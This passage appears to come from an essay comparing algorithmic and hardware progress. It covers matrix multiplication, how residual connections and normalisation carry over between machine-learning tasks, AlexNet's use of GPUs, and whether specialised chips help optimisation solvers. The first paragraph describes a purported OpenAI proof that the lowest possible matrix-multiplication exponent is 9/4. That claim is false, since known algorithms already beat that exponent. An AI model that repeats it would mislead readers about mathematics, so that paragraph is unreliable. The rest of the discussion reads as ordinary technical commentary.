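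Matrix multiplication has a similar history. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiply-adds. Sherry and Thompson's main example of hidden constants is a family of methods that are much faster in theory but have constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a new OpenAI proof, partly checked by computer, that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. For n = 10,000, going from n³ to n^(9/4) would reduce the number of operations by a factor of 1,000 if constants didn't matter. Because they do, a method with that exponent could still be slower on a GPU than the ordinary one.

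### How far do machine-learning advances spread?

Machine learning differs from most of the textbook families because its problems share so many methods. A better way to sort a list doesn't help with route planning, but image recognition, translation and Go can all use the same kinds of layer and the same training method.

Several of the advances behind the 44-fold gain spread to other tasks. Residual connections became well known through image networks, and the Transformer, designed for translation, has one around each of its main blocks. AlphaGo Zero used residual connections and batch normalisation. The Transformer later spread to general language models, images and speech. These techniques therefore don't fit the commenter's picture of a gain confined to one task.

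The size of a gain transfers less reliably. Batch normalisation made one image network 14 times more efficient. Language models mostly use a related technique, layer normalisation, which made training only 1.4 to 1.8 times more efficient in small GPT-2 experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. Standard language models don't use depthwise convolutions at all. So an engineer can expect a good general technique to help with a new task, but can't expect another 44-fold gain.

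AlexNet's success owed much to hardware. In a 2013 email that Grace reprints, the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun credits that success to an old method and a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". The designers could train the network in about a week on one machine and then spend months trying refinements. This supports the view that faster chips also help researchers find better algorithms.

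### Are specialised chips still a general gain?

The claim that chips improve all software fits the period when each new processor simply ran faster, but it fits less well now. Moore's law predicts about a thousandfold gain over twenty years, but Koch and colleagues found that the old solvers ran only about 20 times faster on the new computer. Much of the added capacity went into extra cores and new instructions, which programmers can use only by redesigning or at least recompiling their code. Recent solver research also makes extra cores less useful. A mixed-integer solver works through a tree of smaller problems, and several cores can share a large tree, but researchers have been finding ways to shrink the tree.

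Matrix units speed up an even narrower range of programs. They make dense neural networks much faster but do little for a SAT solver or a database. This hardly matters for training neural networks, because almost every kind multiplies large matrices. A faster matrix unit therefore helps with images, text and games alike, usually without a new training method. In that respect, chips remain more general than a typical algorithmic advance, which someone has to adapt and tune for each task.

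Outside machine learning, people may need new algorithms before they can benefit from these chips. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading optimisation solver that used GPUs. The reason is that most entries in a solver's matrices are zero, and GPUs handle such matrices poorly. A later survey, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, lists GPU acceleration among the field's recent advances.
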